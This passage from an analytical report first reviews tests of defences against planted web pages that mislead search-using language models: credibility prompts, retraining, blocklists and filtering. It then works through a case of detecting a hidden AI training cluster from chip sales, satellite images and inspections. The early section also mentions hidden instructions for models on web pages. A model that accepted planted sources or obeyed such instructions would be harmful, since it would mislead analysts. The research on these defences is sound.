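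This is the anchoring Heuer described, with the first search result as the anchor. The six models in the experiment are no longer the strongest. Chen and colleagues found that some newer models resisted planted pages almost completely, while others often accepted them. Asking two models from different developers does not help if both read the same planted page.

### Tests of defences

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, and Chen and colleagues gave theirs a general warning about manipulated content. Both instructions helped, but neither solved the problem. Chen and colleagues recommend that the search system itself check where a text came from and whether sources are independent.

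Schuster and colleagues also retrained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a text appeared twice. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this retraining cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept most of its original preferences between sources. Those preferences favoured governments, which is a serious limitation for counterdeception because a government can be the source of a doubtful claim, as a ministry was in the Volnoye case.

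Filtering by publisher has produced mixed results. NewsGuard combined its ratings of 35,000 publishers with its database of debunked claims and reported that a model using both repeated none of the false claims in 30 prompts, while ten leading chatbots repeated 20%. NewsGuard sells both products, and the database already covered the kind of claims in the test. Every prompt concerned a falsehood, so the test, like the one with the auditors, could not measure false alarms.

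GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude Sonnet 5. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but claims can also reach a model through sites that nobody would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links in Wikipedia's references and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts, so blocking Pravda does not remove the Wikipedia articles that rely on it.

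Developers can also filter out such sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose training data excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This protects a model from known sites but not from a campaign nobody has identified yet, such as a company's first attempt to mislead.

Human review has had less direct testing. Shah and Ozgur report that a human baseline confirmed the articles contained enough information to answer their questions, which suggests that a person who reads further can find what the models missed. The links under an answer may not show everything the model read, because GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing what it used. An analyst therefore needs a record of every page the model opened, and should read those pages herself for any claim that decides her conclusion. Some web pages also contain hidden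 instructions for models, so a model that reads unfamiliar sites should not be able to send messages or change files.

Greater suspicion has a drawback here too. The model that best resisted false pages in Chen and colleagues' experiment also usually rejected a genuine piece of software, even when no false pages had been planted. A monitor who relied on such a model would be safe from most fake laboratories but might also dismiss the first sparse reports of a real one.

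## Looking for a hidden AI training cluster: a worked case

Planting a false article costs almost nothing, but a training cluster needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. Proposals for international limits on AI therefore rely mostly on counting chips and finding data centres.

Suppose that an invented state has signed an agreement of this kind. It has promised to keep its training runs below an agreed size and to declare every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). A small institute abroad adds up the state's chip purchases from public records. The total exceeds what the declared sites hold by 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the institute wants to know whether the state is hiding a cluster. The gap might be a counting error, since published estimates of Huawei's chip supply differ by far more than that.

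### What satellites and public sources can find

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and asked how small a site could become before each method of checking it stopped working. They thought inspectors could keep declared chips under control, if necessary by switching them off, and that officials could track new chips because so few companies make them. Finding undeclared sites fails first, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building.

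| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Not from its appearance |

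The 10 MW limit comes mainly from a test of a program that picks out data centres on satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis. Such a test can also include only data centres that are already known, so it probably overstates how well the program works.

A cooling tower on a small building is an incongruity in Whaley's sense. A 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres, but only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Even so, in a region with 100,000 small buildings, about 3,000 would have cooling towers, and perhaps one of those would hold a cluster. The analyst therefore needs more signs, such as backup generators and a substation, but these are not fully independent because a hospital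 may have both as well as a cooling tower.

Electricity use has a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, and estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. The computing power that chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents with one generation of chips would hold about 26,000 with chips two years newer. An agreement that limits computing power therefore becomes harder to check from heat and electricity use.

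These estimates mostly assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a state is hiding a cluster, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also derive a rough ceiling from chip sales. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. This ceiling does little to limit the possible size of a hidden site, because the largest known data centre holds roughly that many.

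Other studies reach compatible conclusions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) predicts that satellites and other remote monitoring would detect large AI sites and unusual patterns in electricity use, chip imports and payments, but would not overcome a concerted effort to hide them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters. It recommends using news reports, social media posts and the records of data centre suppliers, especially when inspectors can then visit the suspect site.

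Research is harder to find than a cluster because it needs relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which systematically reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. This could catch people who openly ignore the rules, but a team hiding its work is unlikely to publish.

### How Epoch AI tracks data centres

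The institute can start with Epoch AI's published database of AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers first look for leads in company announcements, news, social media and older databases, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation in the same place. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

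Next they estimate the site's IT power, which is the power that its computing equipment can use. A statistical model predicts the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and size of its fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned they had mistaken another kind of cooler for cooling towers. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It usually has to infer the chip type from the owner and the date, which adds error.

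In September 2026, Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, led Epoch AI's ranking by power capacity with about 946 MW. The November update, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), puts a site at New Carlisle used by Anthropic and Amazon ahead of it, with about 1,037 MW. Epoch generally includes sites that will reach about 100 MW when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States.

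In September 2026 the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power across 86 sites, up from 26% in March, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its latest figure is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. In a note reposted as *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch argues that there are unlikely to be many sites larger than those it knows of, because it looked for the largest first. That inference is reasonable for companies that announce their buildings, but much weaker for a state with a reason to hide a site.

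Epoch also follows sites in China, where it has fewer documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch judged that one building was operating because moving cooling fans had left coloured smears on satellite images, and it later saw water vapour above the building's towers. At another building it also noticed parked cars. For a third, it relied partly on a local government's announcement that the building had passed its completion checks. The estimates also use a reported figure for how full the area's server racks are, which can't be confirmed from satellite images.

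Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. Dividing computing power by electrical power gives about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Horinger and about 1,200 at Colossus 2, a difference that depends on which chips Epoch believes are installed. The missing 50,000 H100-equivalents would need about 40 MW with chips like those at Colossus 2 and over 100 MW with Huawei's. A monitor who knows which chips the state has bought can therefore estimate roughly how big a site to look for.

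Satellite images can also expose exaggeration. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives an example. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and part of the main building still had no visible steel in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so this could be loose publicity rather than deception.

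FAS warns that satellite images are better for following a known site than for finding an unknown one. Commercial images cost from about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing a country of 500,000 square kilometres once would cost at least $7.5 million. The free European images have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to show cleared land but not cooling fans. So the institute needs other evidence to decide where to look.

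### Four explanations and who controls the evidence

Before it searches any further, the institute should write down what could explain the missing chips:

- **Compliance:** the institute has overestimated the state's purchases, and every large site is declared.
- **Concealment:** the state is running a cluster of about 50,000 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site.
- **Exaggeration:** the state has fewer chips than it claims, and its declared sites are partly empty. It hopes that rivals who overestimate its strength will offer it better terms.
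- **Other:** the chips exist but the state has no secret cluster. Smugglers may have resold them abroad, or many small businesses may be using them in sites below the threshold.

The last explanation may still involve deception by smugglers, which Stech and Elsässer would call local. The table shows what the institute should expect to see under the other three:

| Indicator | Compliance | Concealment | Exaggeration | Who controls it |
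|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales minus declared chips | A small gap from counting errors | A gap about the size of the cluster | More chips declared than anyone sold | Foreign manufacturers, unless front companies buy the chips |
| Undeclared site with heavy cooling and a substation | Rare, and has an ordinary use | Likely, unless the state hides it | Rare | The state controls the site, foreign firms the pictures |
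| Moving fans and vapour at declared sites | Match the declared use | Match the declared use | Less activity than declared | The operator, but foreign firms take the pictures |
| Imports of transformers and cooling units | Match the declared sites | Deliveries with no matching site | Too few for the declared sites | Partly foreign suppliers |
| Electricity records | Match the declared sites | An unexplained steady load, or missing records | Too low for the declared sites | The state's utilities |
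| Papers and job adverts | Fit the declared work | Specialists with no visible project | More announcements than staff | The state and its employers |
| Official statements | Deny a secret cluster | Deny a secret cluster | Vague or boastful | The state |

The official denial and the activity at declared sites don't distinguish compliance from concealment, but the activity is some of the best evidence for or against exaggeration. The gap in chip sales counts against exaggeration and in favour of concealment, but it would be almost as likely under the "other" explanation. To distinguish concealment from the "other" explanation, the institute would have to look for the chips on foreign resale markets.

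One ministry could suppress the electricity records, adverts and papers together, so the institute should treat them as one channel. Satellite images are harder to classify because the state cannot edit a foreign company's pictures but does control what is on the ground to photograph. The state has little control over supplier records, but the Sophgo orders showed that a supplier may not know who its real customer is.

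### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that the institute searches and finds no sign of a cluster. Imagine that, if a cluster existed and nobody hid it, a given channel would reveal it with a probability of 0.8. If there were no cluster, the channel would still show something resembling one 5% of the time. Let s be the probability that the state manages to suppress the sign, and assume that a suppressed channel shows nothing at all. The likelihood ratio of seeing nothing is then

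P(nothing | cluster) / P(nothing | no cluster) = (1 − 0.8(1 − s)) / 0.95

| Probability of suppression, s | Likelihood ratio of seeing nothing | Probability of a cluster, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 19% |

An empty channel is strong evidence of compliance if the state cannot hide anything, but almost worthless if the state nearly always succeeds in hiding its activity.

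The 0.8, the 0.05, the values of s and the starting 20% are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often a state succeeds in hiding a cluster. Epoch's coverage gives a rough idea of the detection rate without concealment. If its database had a 46% chance of listing a site, weighted by computing power, and never listed a site that did not exist, a site's absence from it would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.54. Across the confidence interval, the ratio could range from 0.21 to 0.70. For a 1 MW site, which outsiders would rarely notice, it would be close to 1 even without concealment.

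Searching more channels helps only if the state cannot silence them together. With s at 0.5 and three channels that the state has to suppress separately, the ratio is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.25. If one decision suppresses all three or none, it is

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2³) / 0.95³ = 0.504 / 0.857 ≈ 0.59

Three silent channels are then barely better than one. A larger number makes the difference clearer:

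| Channels that show nothing | Suppressed separately | Suppressed together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

The rise in the last column follows from the assumptions. A compliant state would show at least one false sign in ten channels about 40% of the time, so finding none begins to look slightly suspicious. The institute should not rely on this effect, because it depends on a state with a hidden cluster suppressing false signs along with the real ones. If the false signs still appear, the ratio settles at about 0.5 however many channels the institute searches.

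Under either assumption, finding nothing in channels that the state can suppress together cannot lower the ratio much below s. Finding nothing in a single channel that the state cannot suppress would give a ratio of 0.21, which is stronger evidence than finding nothing in any number of the channels it can. The institute should therefore check foreign suppliers' records before it reads more job adverts. Repeating last month's search has the same limitation, unless the state has to hide something new each month and might fail.

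The channels may not be independent even if the state has to suppress each one separately. Suppose the state is equally likely to be clumsy, with s at 0.1, or skilled, with s at 0.9. One silent channel still gives a likelihood ratio of 0.63, because the average s is 0.5. But three silent channels give 0.47 instead of 0.25, because silence on one channel suggests that the state is skilled, which makes silence on the others more likely. A monitor who doesn't know how skilled the state is should therefore be less reassured by several silent channels than multiplying their separate ratios would imply.

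If a sign appears, its likelihood ratio is 0.8(1 − s)/0.05, which is 8 when s is 0.5. This is strong evidence, but an institute watching twenty compliant states through three channels each would expect three false signs. Analysts also need to trace positive reports to their origins, as was the case with Curveball's.

### Asking for access

Jones's answer to an adversary who reveals nothing was to provoke a reaction, as the RAF did with its bait aircraft. The equivalent here is a request for access. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand to visit a suspect site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also borrows a rule from arms control treaties against interfering with other members' satellites and remote sensors. An attempt to interfere would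 itself be a violation, whatever the state was hiding.

The institute has no such rights, but it can ask for a visit, a video call or a site's electricity bills. It could also choose an hour, ask the operator of a declared site to switch off one hall then, and order a satellite picture for the same time. Fans that stop on request would suggest that the equipment is real and running. This would test for exaggeration but would reveal nothing about an undeclared site.

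The institute should choose the place and time itself. If the state chooses, it will learn little more from the visit than Lindbergh did from his tour of German factories. The institute should also decide beforehand how to interpret each answer. The figures below are invented. They assume that a state with a hidden cluster refuses a short-notice visit 80% of the time and otherwise admits visitors only where there is nothing to find. A compliant state refuses 30% of the time, because it may have military or commercial secrets. The refusal rate is 60% if the state is exaggerating and 40% under the other explanations.

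| Stage | Compliance | Concealment | Exaggeration | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| After finding the gap in chip sales | 34% | 26% | 2% | 38% |
| After three silent channels that the state controls together | 38% | 17% | 2% | 42% |
| Then, if it refuses a visit | 26% | 32% | 3% | 39% |
| Or, if it allows a visit that finds nothing | 47% | 6% | 2% | 45% |

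For the second row, the chance of seeing such a gap is 15% under compliance, 70% under concealment, 5% under exaggeration and 50% under the other explanations. These estimates affect the result more than any later step. If the institute's count of chip sales were so inaccurate that a compliant state would show the same gap half the time, the probability of concealment in that row would be about 15% instead of 26%.

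The request is useful whether the state agrees or refuses. A refusal nearly doubles the probability of concealment, while allowing the visit cuts it by almost two-thirds. Neither answer much changes the probability of the "other" explanation, which is the most likely or close to it throughout. Asking to visit more buildings would not change that probability much either, but it would shift if some of the missing chips were found for sale in another country.

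A one-in-three chance of concealment is too low to justify a public accusation, and a false accusation could also damage the agreement. Plan A is a 2026 proposal for slowing AI development, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its writers, argues that the collapse of such a deal seems a bigger risk than a covert project. That is one author's judgment, and someone who thought a secret cluster could quickly become dangerous would act at a lower probability. In either case, the institute can publish the gap, its assumptions and the refused request, and ask the treaty's inspectors to choose a site to inspect.
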